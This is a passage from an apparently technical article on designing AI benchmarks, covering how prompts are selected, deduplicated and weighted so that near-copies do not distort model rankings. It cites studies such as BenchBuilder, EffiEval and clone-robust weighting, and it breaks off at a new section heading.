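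Selecting for separability has the same weakness, because a right-or-wrong prompt has the highest separability, 0.5, when half the models solve it. Twelve prompts that only the best five of ten models solve would all have this value, but they couldn't rank those five models. Suppose instead that only the best model solves the first prompt, only the best two solve the second, and so on up to the ninth. These nine prompts rank all ten models, although their average separability is just 0.37. Choosing the most separating prompts can therefore narrow the range of difficulty even in a benchmark that tests a single skill.

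The second warning comes from Raymond Cattell, who studied personality with questionnaires. Answers to a question depend partly on the trait the questionnaire measures and partly on something specific to that question. Someone's answer to "Do you enjoy parties?" reflects sociability, but also their feelings about parties. In a varied questionnaire, these specific parts mostly cancel out. If ten questions ask about parties in different words, the specific parts add up, and the analysis produces what looks like a strong general trait. Cattell called this a bloated specific.

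Suppose sociability accounts for 30% of the variation in answers to each question, the specific part for 50%, and random error for 20%.

| Ten questions | Correlation between two questions | Reliability of the total | Variation in the total due to sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| On different situations | 0.3 | 0.81 | 81% |
| All about parties | 0.8 | 0.98 | 37% |

The narrow questionnaire scores higher on the usual measure of reliability but measures sociability much less well. An AI benchmark with many variants of one template has the same problem if its designer selects prompts by discrimination, because the variants inflate one another's discrimination values.

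### Prompts that every model passes

A prompt that every model solves doesn't affect the ranking, but it can still be worth keeping if the benchmark is also used to check whether a model meets a minimum standard. Driving examiners, for example, check that people stop at red lights even though nearly everyone does.

James Popham and T. R. Husek made this argument about school tests in *Implications of Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (1969). Some tests compare students with each other, while others check whether each student has mastered a subject. Scores on a good test of mastery may barely vary if the teaching worked. A question that everyone answers correctly should stay in such a test if it covers something students need to know.

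For an AI model, the standard might be that it never invents a drug dose or deletes files without permission. If twenty models pass every prompt that tests this, the prompts don't help rank them. But the twenty-first model may fail, and an evaluator who had deleted the prompts would miss it. Having more of these prompts also puts a tighter limit on a model's true failure rate. If a model passes all of 30 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. If it passes all of 300, the limit is about 1%. Paraphrases of the same few situations would tighten the limit much less.

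Evaluators should also report results on minimum standards, such as not inventing a drug dose, separately from results on difficult problems. If the two are averaged, a model can make up for an invented dose by solving more math problems. Reporting them separately also lets evaluators choose ranking prompts that separate models without requiring the same of safety prompts.

### Filtering for quality and sampling by topic

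One way to get both separation and breadth is to filter prompts for quality and then spread the selection over many topics. Li and colleagues did this with BenchBuilder, the procedure behind Arena-Hard-Auto. They started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English prompts. They then grouped similar prompts into 4,000 topics, using an embedding model and a clustering program.

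GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. From the more than 500 remaining topics, they picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each. Rating all 200,000 prompts cost about $500.

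A test of whether the quality score was related to separation compared three pairs of models on 50 prompts sampled at each score from 0 to 7. The stronger model in each pair tended to win by more on prompts with higher scores. Selecting high-scoring prompts therefore favours those that separate models, even though the scores aren't based on any model's results.

Taking two prompts per topic limits the weight of popular requests. A topic with a thousand prompts gets the same 0.4% of the benchmark as a topic with fifty. But this does not balance skills, because one skill can span many topics. If 100 of the 250 topics involve programming, programming gets 40% of the weight.

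The quality filter narrows the benchmark much more, since it removes about seven topics in eight. Some of these contain greetings and other trivial prompts, but others contain ordinary requests. "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low, for example, while game development and mathematical proofs scored high. A prompt must have at least six of the seven qualities, so a request for a love poem would probably fail. It may be specific, creative and useful, but it hardly calls for domain knowledge, technical accuracy or problem-solving. Li and colleagues describe the final set as mostly technical problem-solving. The same filter would probably remove most of the writing prompts from the benchmark of X and Y.

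The filter does improve agreement with human votes. Li and colleagues applied BenchBuilder to 150,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared the 250 prompts it selected with 250 chosen at random.

| 250 prompts from WildChat | Model pairs separated | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|
| BenchBuilder selection | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| Random selection | 75.6% | 45.5% |

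The random set separated three quarters of the pairs but ranked the models quite differently from human voters. It used neither the quality filter nor sampling by topic, so the comparison can't show which of them produced the improvement. The comparison also doesn't show that the selection is broad, because a technical benchmark can match the overall human ranking if the models that are best at technical work are also the ones people prefer for most other things.

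To keep writing in the benchmark, a designer could set a separate cut-off for each skill and keep the most separating writing prompts, even if they separate models less well than the average programming prompt. This fixes the weight of each skill before any prompts are selected.

### Measuring what each new prompt adds

Fixed quotas require a list of skills. An alternative is to value each prompt by what it adds to those already in the set, so that a second copy is worth less than the first. The determinant criterion, from the statistical theory of experimental design, does this when it is known how much each prompt depends on each ability. Daniel Segall applied it to computerised tests of several abilities in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing* (1996).

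Suppose an evaluator describes each prompt by two loadings, which say how steeply success rises with arithmetic ability and with coding ability. There are three candidates, and the evaluator can keep two:

- prompt A has loadings (3, 0)
- prompt B is a copy of A, with loadings (3, 0)
- prompt C has loadings (0, 2)

One simple rule is to choose the prompts with the largest sum of squared loadings. A and B give 9 + 9 = 18, while A and C give 9 + 4 = 13, so this rule selects the two copies.

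The determinant criterion keeps a separate total for each ability. Each total starts at 1, which represents what the evaluator knows before seeing any results, and the squared loadings are added to it. Because none of these prompts depends on both abilities, the determinant is simply the product of the two totals:

| Prompts kept | Sum of squared loadings | Arithmetic total | Coding total | Determinant |
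|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 | 1 + 18 = 19 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 19 |
| A and C | 13 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 50 |

The determinant is 50 for one prompt of each kind and 19 for two arithmetic prompts. This is because the standard error for each ability is 1 divided by the square root of its total. Two arithmetic prompts reduce the error for arithmetic from 1 to 0.23 but leave the error for coding at 1. One prompt of each kind reduces the errors to 0.32 for arithmetic and 0.45 for coding. If some prompts depend on both abilities, the evaluator sums the products of the loadings in a 2 × 2 table and takes its determinant, which also accounts for the overlap.

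The criterion makes repeated prompts less likely to be selected, but it can still select them. After A, adding its copy B multiplies the determinant by 1.9. If C's loading on coding were 0.9 instead of 2, adding C would multiply it by only 1.81, so B would be selected. The formula also counts B's result as new evidence. If a model always gives the same answer to both copies, B adds nothing, and a factor of 1.9 is too high. The evaluator therefore still has to find exact copies first. The criterion also never selects a prompt that every model passes, so checks of minimum standards need a separate set.

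Estimating loadings also usually requires results from many models. *EffiEval* avoids this by using a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, it records which neurons contribute strongly to the answer. It then builds a subset one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt that activates the most neurons not yet covered. An exact copy of a prompt already in the subset activates the same neurons, so it adds no coverage. The resulting subset is guaranteed to cover at least about 63% as many neurons as the best possible subset of the same size.

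The paper argues against choosing the prompts on which models differ most, because selecting prompts by the models' performance can bias the comparison between them. Its own method selects prompts without considering whether the models' answers are right. To test this method, the researchers ranked 17 models on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks and compared each ranking with the one from the full benchmark. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. The table also includes *tinyBenchmarks*, a published set of short benchmarks whose prompts were chosen with an item response model.

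| Benchmark | Random prompts | *tinyBenchmarks* | *EffiEval* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GSM8K* | 0.874 | 0.796 | 0.959 |
| *ARC Challenge* | 0.865 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| *HellaSwag* | 0.910 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| *MMLU* | 0.858 | 0.878 | 0.891 |

The gains over random prompts are small except on *GSM8K*. The 17 models form 136 pairs, and the improvement on *MMLU* reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order from about ten to about seven.

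The results also depend on which model supplies the neurons. When *EffiEval* selected 2,082 *MMLU* questions with Llama 3.1 8B, tau was 0.985, compared with 0.968 for random questions. With Qwen2.5 7B, tau was 0.888. The paper attributes the drop to easy questions that hardly distinguish the models. Questions that cover many neurons can therefore still separate models poorly.

### Short versions can copy the original's faults

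A subset can reproduce the full ranking, and so have a high tau, without covering the full range of skills. *EffiEval* also tested *metabench*, another short benchmark, which uses item response models to remove less informative prompts. The 96 *MMLU* questions in *metabench* come from only 37 of the exam's 57 subjects. Yet they reproduced the *MMLU* ranking better than the 96 questions chosen by *EffiEval*, with a tau of 0.933 compared with 0.885.

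The missing subjects are weaker evidence of narrowing than they seem, because *MMLU*'s subjects differ greatly in size and a random draw of about 100 questions would reach only around 40 of them. *tinyBenchmarks* covers 46, more than expected by chance. *EffiEval*'s 2,082 questions cover all 57, but so would almost any random set of that size. The comparison does show that a subset can leave out 20 subjects and still rank the models almost as the whole exam does, which fits the finding that most *MMLU*-style subjects rank models in nearly the same order.

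Wang and colleagues optimise for the full score directly. After EssenceBench has removed prompts that are too similar, it searches for the subset that best predicts each model's accuracy on the whole benchmark. The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with random subsets, scores each by its prediction error, combines the better ones, makes a few random changes and repeats. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, for models that the search had not used:

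| Benchmark | Random, 50 prompts | EssenceBench, 50 prompts | Random, 500 prompts | EssenceBench, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GSM8K* | 3.69 | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| *HellaSwag* | 2.57 | 2.26 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| *MMLU* | 3.50 | 2.41 | 1.17 | 0.60 |

On *GSM8K*, EssenceBench with 200 prompts was more accurate than *metabench*'s method with 500. On *HellaSwag*, which has about 10,000 prompts, 400 were enough to keep every model within 5% of its original place. That is good for a rough ranking, but on a list of 1,000 models, 5% is 50 places. The test models also came from the same leaderboard as those used in the search, so the errors could be larger for a new generation of models with different strengths. Before the search, Wang and colleagues also removed prompts on which models' results varied little, which would include most checks of minimum standards.

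A subset that scores perfectly on this kind of test preserves any imbalance in the original benchmark. In the version of the X and Y benchmark with eight arithmetic prompts, four coding prompts and four writing prompts, X scores 70% and Y scores 65%. A subset of two arithmetic prompts, one coding prompt and one writing prompt has the same expected scores. It is a quarter of the size and contains fewer repeats, but arithmetic still gets half the weight. A balanced subset with one prompt of each kind would have expected scores of 63.3% for X and 66.7% for Y. It would fail the usual test because it puts the models in a different order from the full benchmark.

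Removing similar prompts first, as EssenceBench does, doesn't solve this problem if the remaining prompts are then chosen to predict the score on the original set. *EffiEval* notes that some datasets test the same ability repeatedly, and that preserving the original ranking may then be the wrong goal.

Choosing which metrics to keep raises the same question. Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Metritocracy*, observe that evaluators often want a "representative" subset of metrics but rarely define the word, and they propose formal definitions based on voting theory. One requires that, for any cutoff in the ranking, the chosen metrics place each model above it about as often as the full set does. This protects a model from losing all the metrics that favour it. But if the full set contains five near-copies of one metric, a representative subset will give those copies a large share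 too.

A short benchmark should therefore match the target distribution. The full benchmark is a good stand-in for that target only if it already has the same distribution. When the target is a balance of skills, the evaluator can reweight the full benchmark's score to reflect that balance, then look for a subset that predicts the reweighted score.

### Is a diverse benchmark less stable?

A broader benchmark may rank models less stably. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare a benchmark to an election in which tasks vote on models. They define diversity as how much the tasks' rankings disagree, from 0 when every task ranks the models identically to 1 when the rankings are unrelated. They define sensitivity as the largest change in the overall ranking that they can produce by altering the tasks without changing how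 any one task ranks the models.

For benchmarks that average scores, the alteration is to replace some of the correct answers with random ones. If a share k of a task's answers stays intact, a model's expected score on that task becomes

new score = k × old score + (1 − k) × score on random answers.

The last term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The first term has the same effect as giving the task a weight of k. Corrupting half of the coding and writing answers on the X and Y benchmark would leave X ahead at arithmetic and Y at the other two skills. But those two skills would count half as much, so X would move into first place.

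Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive corruption on seven such benchmarks, usually keeping at least 1% of each task's answers intact. Diversity and sensitivity correlated at 0.96, though that figure includes artificial benchmarks used as reference points, such as a single task copied 100 times, which had no diversity and was perfectly stable. Among real benchmarks, *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst corruption they found reversed 12% of model pairs. The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst corruption reversed 54% of pairs.

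Much of this relationship follows from how averages work, since weights matter more when the tasks disagree more. It is not a reason to give a benchmark less variety, because the copied task is stable due to its inability to show any difference between skills. Zhang and Hardt call the alterations irrelevant because they preserve each task's ranking, but a task's weight is very relevant to a user who needs some skills more than others.

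The worst case is also extreme, since keeping 1% of one task's answers and all of another's amounts to weighting the second task 100 times as heavily as the first. When every task kept at least half its answers, the worst corruption reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, though one of the 100 models still moved about 45 places. Some of that instability reflects closely matched models, because Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 entries. The diversity measure also can't distinguish different skills from noise.

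The other eleven benchmarks rank models by how often they beat the others, so the search added weaker models instead of corrupting answers. In one example, three models are compared on nine tasks, and the first two win ten comparisons each. A fourth model is then added that loses to the second model on all nine tasks but beats the first on three. The second model then has 19 wins and the first has 16, although the results between the original three haven't changed. Diversity and sensitivity were also correlated on these benchmarks, but less strongly, at 0.61.

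In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) argue that benchmarks disagree partly because some models have had more practice at certain tasks. Before testing 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks, they fine-tuned the models on that benchmark's training questions. The average tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

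If unequal practice causes much of the diversity, a developer who plans to fine-tune a model can rely on fewer benchmarks. The original rankings are still the relevant ones for people who use a model without fine-tuning it, because they benefit from whatever practice it has already had. The experiment covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice.

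The second reply is more theoretical. Zhang and Hardt had used Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to show that no reasonable way of combining rankings can always ignore irrelevant models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, point out that the theorem assumes any combination of rankings could occur. They treat metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters, and let a majority of metrics decide each pair of models. This can produce a cycle. On the formal logic questions of *MMLU*, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one.

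Such circles can't occur when the rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line, for instance from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Speed might rank the smallest model first and accuracy the largest, so the metrics can give opposite rankings and still produce a consistent overall ranking. Adding a model doesn't change the order of the others, provided the rankings remain single-peaked. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them (41%), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 *MMLU* subjects.

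Diversity and stability are therefore compatible in some real cases, at least when the change is the addition of a new model. But majority voting does not protect against repeated metrics. If three of five metrics are copies of one another, they alone determine the result of every comparison.

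## Removing copies or making them share weight

Deleting copies is the simplest way to stop them from distorting a ranking, and it works well for exact copies. To delete near-duplicates, the evaluator also has to choose how similar two prompts must be to count as copies.

### Choosing a threshold

A single project can need more than one similarity threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used two to clean a model's training data. It cut each text into overlapping seven-character fragments and scored each pair of texts by the share of all their fragments that appeared in both. Two training texts counted as duplicates at 0.95. The threshold was 0.80 if one of the texts came from a benchmark, to catch more test questions that had leaked into the training data.

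Suppose someone changes one digit in a 200-character arithmetic prompt. The prompt contains 194 fragments and the change alters seven of them, so the similarity between the two versions is 187/201, or 0.93. They count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.95. In a 60-character prompt, the same change lowers the similarity to 47/61, or 0.77, which is below both thresholds.

Embeddings have the same problem. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on breaking text into separate factual claims, measures similarity by the cosine between embeddings. At a threshold of 0.80, "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" can count as duplicates, although they state different facts. At 0.95, the method misses paraphrases such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y". A threshold of 0.92 worked well for these claims, but there is no reason to expect it to suit another embedding model or a set of math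 problems.

The choice of method can greatly change how many prompts are removed. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, among 13,197 real user prompts from WildChat, exact matching flagged 5.8% as duplicates, while matching three-word fragments at a threshold of 0.9 flagged 31.3%. The method that removes more prompts may not leave a cleaner set. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) compared an embedding filter with SimHash, which gives similar texts similar short codes. The embedding filter removed 14.7% of the prompts and SimHash removed 6.8%, but the embedding filter left more near-duplicates behind and wrongly removed more prompts with distinct content.

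### A related prompt can still add evidence

Deletion also throws away information unless the deleted prompt is an exact copy. If a skill's total weight stays fixed, extra prompts make the score for that skill more precise without making the skill more important. When the errors are independent, the variance of the overall score is

sum over skills of (w² × v / n),

where w is the skill's weight, v is the variance of one measurement and n is the number of measurements. With eight equally weighted skills, each measured once and equally noisy, every skill contributes an eighth of the variance. Four more independent measurements of one skill cut its contribution by 80%, which lowers the total by 10%. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, found the same 10% reduction in a simulation with artificial models. Exact copies left the error unchanged.

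### Weights that fall as similarity rises

An evaluator can instead keep every prompt and make similar ones share their weight. Lin and Lin use an inverse-density rule:

weight of a prompt = 1 / (sum of its similarities to all prompts, including itself).

A prompt has a similarity of 1 to itself, so a prompt unlike any other has a weight of 1. Two exact copies have a weight of 1/2 each, and ten have 1/10 each. The evaluator then divides all the weights by their total so they add up to 1.

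Suppose someone copies each of the four arithmetic prompts in the twelve-prompt benchmark once, and the original twelve have no similarity to one another. The eight arithmetic prompts each get a weight of 1/2, for a total of 4, which is the same total as coding has and as writing has. Arithmetic is back to a third of the score, and Y leads again by 66.7% to 63.3%. With plain averaging, X would lead by 70% to 65%.

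If the new prompts are only near-duplicates, the correction is partial:

| Similarity of each new prompt to its original | Weight of each arithmetic prompt | Arithmetic's share of the score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 0.50 | 33.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 35.7% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 45.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% |
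| 0 (unrelated) | 1.00 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% |

The weights change gradually, so no prompt vanishes because of a tiny difference in wording. But the evaluator still has to decide how quickly similarity should fall with distance. Lin and Lin use

similarity = e^(−d² / (2h²)),

where d is the distance between two embeddings and h is a width. At a distance of h the similarity is 0.61, and at 2h it is 0.14. They set h to a quarter of the median distance between entries. For a set of fourteen benchmarks, the weights then added up to 12.5 before rescaling, as if there were 12.5 distinct benchmarks. When h was equal to the median distance, the total was only 1.5, so the rule treated nearly all fourteen as copies of one another.

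Copies can also take weight from similar prompts. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and none to the rest of the benchmark. Each starts with a weight of 1/1.5, or 0.67. If someone adds four exact copies of A, the five versions together weigh 5/5.5, or 0.91, while B's weight falls to 1/3.5, or 0.29. A's share of the pair's weight rises from 50% to 76%. The rule fully cancels the effect of copies only when the copied prompt has no close neighbours.

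### Five requirements and a conflict

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, begin with the properties that a good weighting rule should have. They assume that the evaluator knows the distance between every pair of tasks, and they list these requirements:

- **Positivity:** every task has some weight.
- **Symmetry:** tasks in interchangeable positions have equal weights. If all tasks are equally far apart, for instance, they all count the same.
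- **Clone fairness:** two nearly identical tasks have nearly equal weights.
- **Continuity:** slightly changing the tasks changes their weights only slightly.
- **Locality:** adding a near-copy of a task has almost no effect on the weights of tasks farther away than a chosen distance, α.

Deletion fails positivity because the deleted task gets zero weight. It also fails continuity because a small edit can move a pair across the threshold. Plain averaging fails locality because every added copy reduces the weight of all the other tasks. The inverse-density rule comes closer to locality but doesn't fully satisfy it. In the example of A and B, the copies reduced the pair's combined weight from 1.33 to 1.19, so prompts unrelated to either gained a little weight after rescaling.

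Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the other requirements conflict with class-wise continuity, the natural requirement that a group of near-copies have almost the same total weight as the original. Suppose a benchmark has one writing prompt and three versions of an arithmetic prompt. Versions 1 and 2 differ by a comma, and version 3 is a close paraphrase.

1. If the three versions were a single prompt, symmetry would give arithmetic and writing half the weight each.
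2. Versions 1 and 2 are so close that class-wise continuity treats them as one prompt. That leaves two arithmetic prompts, the merged one and the paraphrase, with a quarter each.
3. Versions 1 and 2 divide their quarter, so each has an eighth.

The paraphrase therefore counts twice as much as version 1 or version 2, even when it is almost identical to them, provided that those two are much closer to each other. But clone fairness requires nearly identical prompts to have nearly equal weights, here about a sixth each. Symmetry and class-wise continuity together thus rule out clone fairness.

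Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness and give up class-wise continuity, but locality still provides much of the same protection. If a task has no neighbours within α, adding near-copies of it barely changes the other tasks' weights, so the copies can only split the original's weight.

Their first rule that meets all five requirements draws a ball around each task and splits every region of space equally among the tasks whose balls cover it. The proof covers only straight-line distance. Calculating the weights exactly could involve around 2ⁿ regions for n tasks, so in practice they have to be estimated by random sampling.

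### Averaging over thresholds

A newer rule works with any distance and is much faster to compute. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, developed it mainly for social media, where one group can post thousands of reworded versions of the same claim. They argue that no single threshold can reliably separate duplicates from independent content, so they average over many. In its simplest form, the rule has four steps:

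1. Pick a threshold r and link every pair of tasks whose distance is at most r.
2. Group together tasks that are linked to each other and to exactly the same other tasks.
3. Give every group the same total weight and divide it equally within the group.
4. Repeat this for all thresholds from 0 to α and average the weights.

Suppose prompt A has a near-copy at a distance of 0.1, an unrelated prompt C is at a distance of 1 from both, and α is 0.5. For thresholds below 0.1 there are no links, so each prompt has a third of the weight. For all higher thresholds, A and its copy form one group, and C has half. The lower thresholds make up 20% of the range, so C's average weight is

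20% × 1/3 + 80% × 1/2 = 46.7%.

C had 50% of the weight before the copy was added. No matter how many more copies are added, all 0.1 apart, C's weight never falls below 80% × 1/2, or 40%. With plain averaging, it would approach zero.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. When all thresholds up to α count equally, the combined weight of a task and its near-copies is at most

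(original weight of all tasks within α) + 2n²ρ/α,

where n is the original number of tasks and ρ is the greatest distance between the copied task and any of its near-copies. The number of copies does not appear in the formula. For exact copies ρ is zero, so they can't gain any weight beyond what the task and its neighbours already had.

The guarantee is much weaker for paraphrases. In the example, n is 2 and ρ/α is 0.2, so the formula limits the gain only to 160 percentage points, although the true gain is at most 10. On a twelve-prompt benchmark, it guarantees a gain below 10 points only if every copy lies within about α/2,900 of the original. The rule can work far better than its guarantee, as in the example, but whether it does so on real data has to be tested.

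Both papers take the distance as given, and the axioms do not test whether it is a good one. In the RedundantQA experiment, the gte-Qwen2 embedding matched more decoys than paraphrases. With that distance, a rule could satisfy every axiom and still make different questions share weight and let some real paraphrases count twice. Game-based ratings, covered in the next section, use the models' results and do not need a distance.

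### A test on 148 benchmarks

Lin and Lin tested shared weights on whole benchmarks, using scores that developers had published. Their table has 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks, but only 5,371 scores, so about 90% of it is empty. A plain average would favour models whose developers reported easier benchmarks. To correct for this, Lin and Lin fitted a curve to each benchmark:

expected score = Φ(a(θ − b)).

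As in the item response model, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is the slope. Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each model's estimated ability is the value that brings its expected scores closest to its reported scores, with more heavily weighted benchmarks counting more. The weights follow the inverse-density rule, with distances calculated from short written descriptions of the benchmarks.

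Lin and Lin added four exact copies of one benchmark and ranked the models again, repeating this separately for each of eight benchmarks. Models moved an average of 1.95 places when every benchmark had equal weight in the fit, but only 0.63 places with inverse-density weights. When the ranking used a plain average of standardised scores instead of fitted curves, they moved an average of 5.91 places. With inverse-density weights, the average movement rose to 0.96 places when the copies had reworded descriptions.

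Sorting benchmarks into fixed groups, as Ailem and colleagues did with prompts, was less stable. When Lin and Lin grouped benchmarks by their descriptions and gave each group equal weight, rankings shifted by an average of 0.88 places for exact copies and 1.44 for reworded ones.

Some models moved much further than these averages. With inverse-density weights, one model moved 44 places, compared with a maximum of 73 under equal weights. Part of the remaining movement occurs because copies also reduce the weights of similar benchmarks, and part comes from refitting the curves. When Lin and Lin told the program which entries were copies and split the original weight among them, the average movement fell to 0.15 places. It fell to zero when they also used these weights for the starting estimates of ability. An evaluator who knows which entries are exact copies therefore has no reason to rely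 on approximate similarity.

A ranking can be stable without being useful, so Lin and Lin also tested whether the weights helped predict results on other benchmarks. They withheld benchmarks together with any related ones, estimated the models' abilities from the rest, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking on each withheld benchmark. In a test with 50 withheld benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.839 with inverse-density weights and 0.840 with equal weights. In a larger test with 120, the averages were 0.802 and 0.799, respectively, and neither test showed a statistically clear difference.

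Adding benchmarks made a bigger difference. In the larger test, replacing ten selected benchmarks with the full collection raised the correlation from 0.765 to 0.802 with inverse-density weights, and by almost as much with equal weights. This supports keeping benchmarks, although the gain did not come only from related ones, because the full collection also covered more subjects. After Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with inconsistent test settings, the gain shrank to 0.024 and was no longer significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

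### When models report different benchmarks

Sharing weight can make a ranking less stable if some models have scores for only some of the copies in a group. Suppose three benchmarks test arithmetic, coding and writing, and someone lists the arithmetic benchmark four more times under other names. Model X's developer reports only the original three scores, while model Y's developer reports all seven. For simplicity, each model's overall score is a weighted average of its reported scores.

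| Weighting | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every reported score | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| One shared weight for each benchmark | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| Weights recalculated for each model | 63.3% | 66.7% |

With equal weights, Y's five arithmetic scores pull it down and wrongly put X ahead. With shared weights, each arithmetic score has a weight of 1/5. This gives arithmetic its full weight for Y, which has all five scores, but X has only one. Arithmetic, X's best skill, therefore makes up just 9% of its score, and X trails by 13 points instead of 3.3.

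Fixed weights can solve this only by deleting the copies. The original benchmark needs a weight of 1 for arithmetic to count fully in X's score, and the four copies then need a weight of 0 for arithmetic to count no more than that in Y's score. Lin and Lin prove a more general version of this.

They solve this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks for which it has scores. X's single arithmetic score then has a weight of 1, while Y's five have weights of 1/5 each. To test this, Lin and Lin again added four copies of a benchmark but gave the copied scores to only some of the models that had the original score. The table shows how many places models moved on average.

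| Models with the copied scores | Equal weights | Inverse density, one weight per benchmark | Averaged thresholds, one weight per benchmark | Inverse density, separate weights per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Berriaud and colleagues' rule that averages over thresholds was best when every model had the copies, but it lost most of its advantage when few models did. Using separate weights for each model gave less movement than equal weights in all 88 scenarios.

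Incomplete reporting is common in the real data. Only about 36% of the models scored on a typical benchmark also have a score on the benchmark with the most similar description. The per-model correction therefore matters for a table compiled from developers' announcements, but it makes no difference when every model takes every test. Lin and Lin devised the correction after finding the reversal and tested it partly on the same data, so it still needs a test on new data. It also did not clearly improve predictions of withheld rankings.

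### Shared questions in a published average

The OpenVLM Leaderboard ranks models that interpret images, and some of its questions count toward two of the scores it averages. Its main ranking is the plain average of eight benchmarks, including MMStar and MathVista, according to *VLMEvalKit* (2024). *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same eight as the leaderboard's default.

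MMStar's designers selected its 1,500 questions from six older benchmarks. Models could answer many of the older questions without seeing the picture, so the designers looked for questions that required it (*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, 2024). According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), 345 of the 1,500 questions come from MathVista, a set of visual math problems. Lin and Lin give an example in which the same timetable, question and four answer choices appear in both benchmarks.

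Each benchmark makes up 12.5% of the leaderboard average. The 345 questions are 23% of MMStar, so they add 2.9 percentage points to MathVista's weight, for a total of 15.4%. A model that scores 10 points higher than a rival on these questions gains about 0.3 points in the overall average from their second appearance, which matters only for models that are nearly tied.

Besides its MathVista questions, MMStar includes 196 from AI2D and 100 from MMMU, which are both among the eight. Questions from these three benchmarks make up 43% of MMStar. Another 366 come from MMBench, which is also in the average, but the leaderboard seems to use a different part of it.

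Deleting the 345 shared questions from MMStar would stop them from being counted twice, but it would also upset the benchmark's balance of 250 questions for each of six abilities. It would probably remove much of the mathematics category. A better solution is to keep each shared question in both benchmarks at half its usual weight. This requires each model's results on individual questions, because a benchmark's total score doesn't show how a model did on the shared questions.

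### Stable weights can still be wrong

Inverse-density weights can be stable when prompts are copied and still give a skill the wrong importance. Suppose the four original arithmetic prompts are worded alike, with a similarity of 0.5 to one another, while the coding and writing prompts all differ. Each arithmetic prompt then has a weight of 1/2.5, or 0.4, so arithmetic makes up a sixth of the score instead of a third, and Y's lead over X grows from 3.3 points to 11.7. Copying all four arithmetic prompts would not change these scores, but the designer never chose to make arithmetic count 40% as much as coding.

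This can happen because similar descriptions are weak evidence of similar results. In a separate set of tasks from *BIG-Bench*, Lin and Lin removed the effect of general ability and checked whether tasks with similar descriptions still had correlated results. The association was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. Descriptions helped find tasks that shared exact questions, but simply comparing characters in the descriptions worked better.

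The wording of a benchmark's description also affects how much weight its entries share. Lin and Lin added scores from Artificial Analysis, which had run its own tests on thirteen of the benchmarks in the collection, to the developers' scores. With equal weights, this raised the thirteen benchmarks' share of the total weight from 33.8% to 44.1%. With separate inverse-density weights for each model, the share rose from 33.7% to only 35.9% if both sources used the same description of each benchmark. It rose to 39.4% if the two descriptions of the same benchmark were written independently.

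An evaluator with a target distribution can avoid the largest of these errors by fixing each skill's total weight first, then using similarity only to divide that weight among the skill's prompts. Suppose arithmetic must carry a third of the total weight, and five of its six prompts are copies of one addition problem while the sixth tests division. Equal weights would give division a sixth of arithmetic's weight, while inverse-density weights would give it half. Whether addition and division should count equally still depends on the ranking's purpose.

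## Ratings that ignore copies

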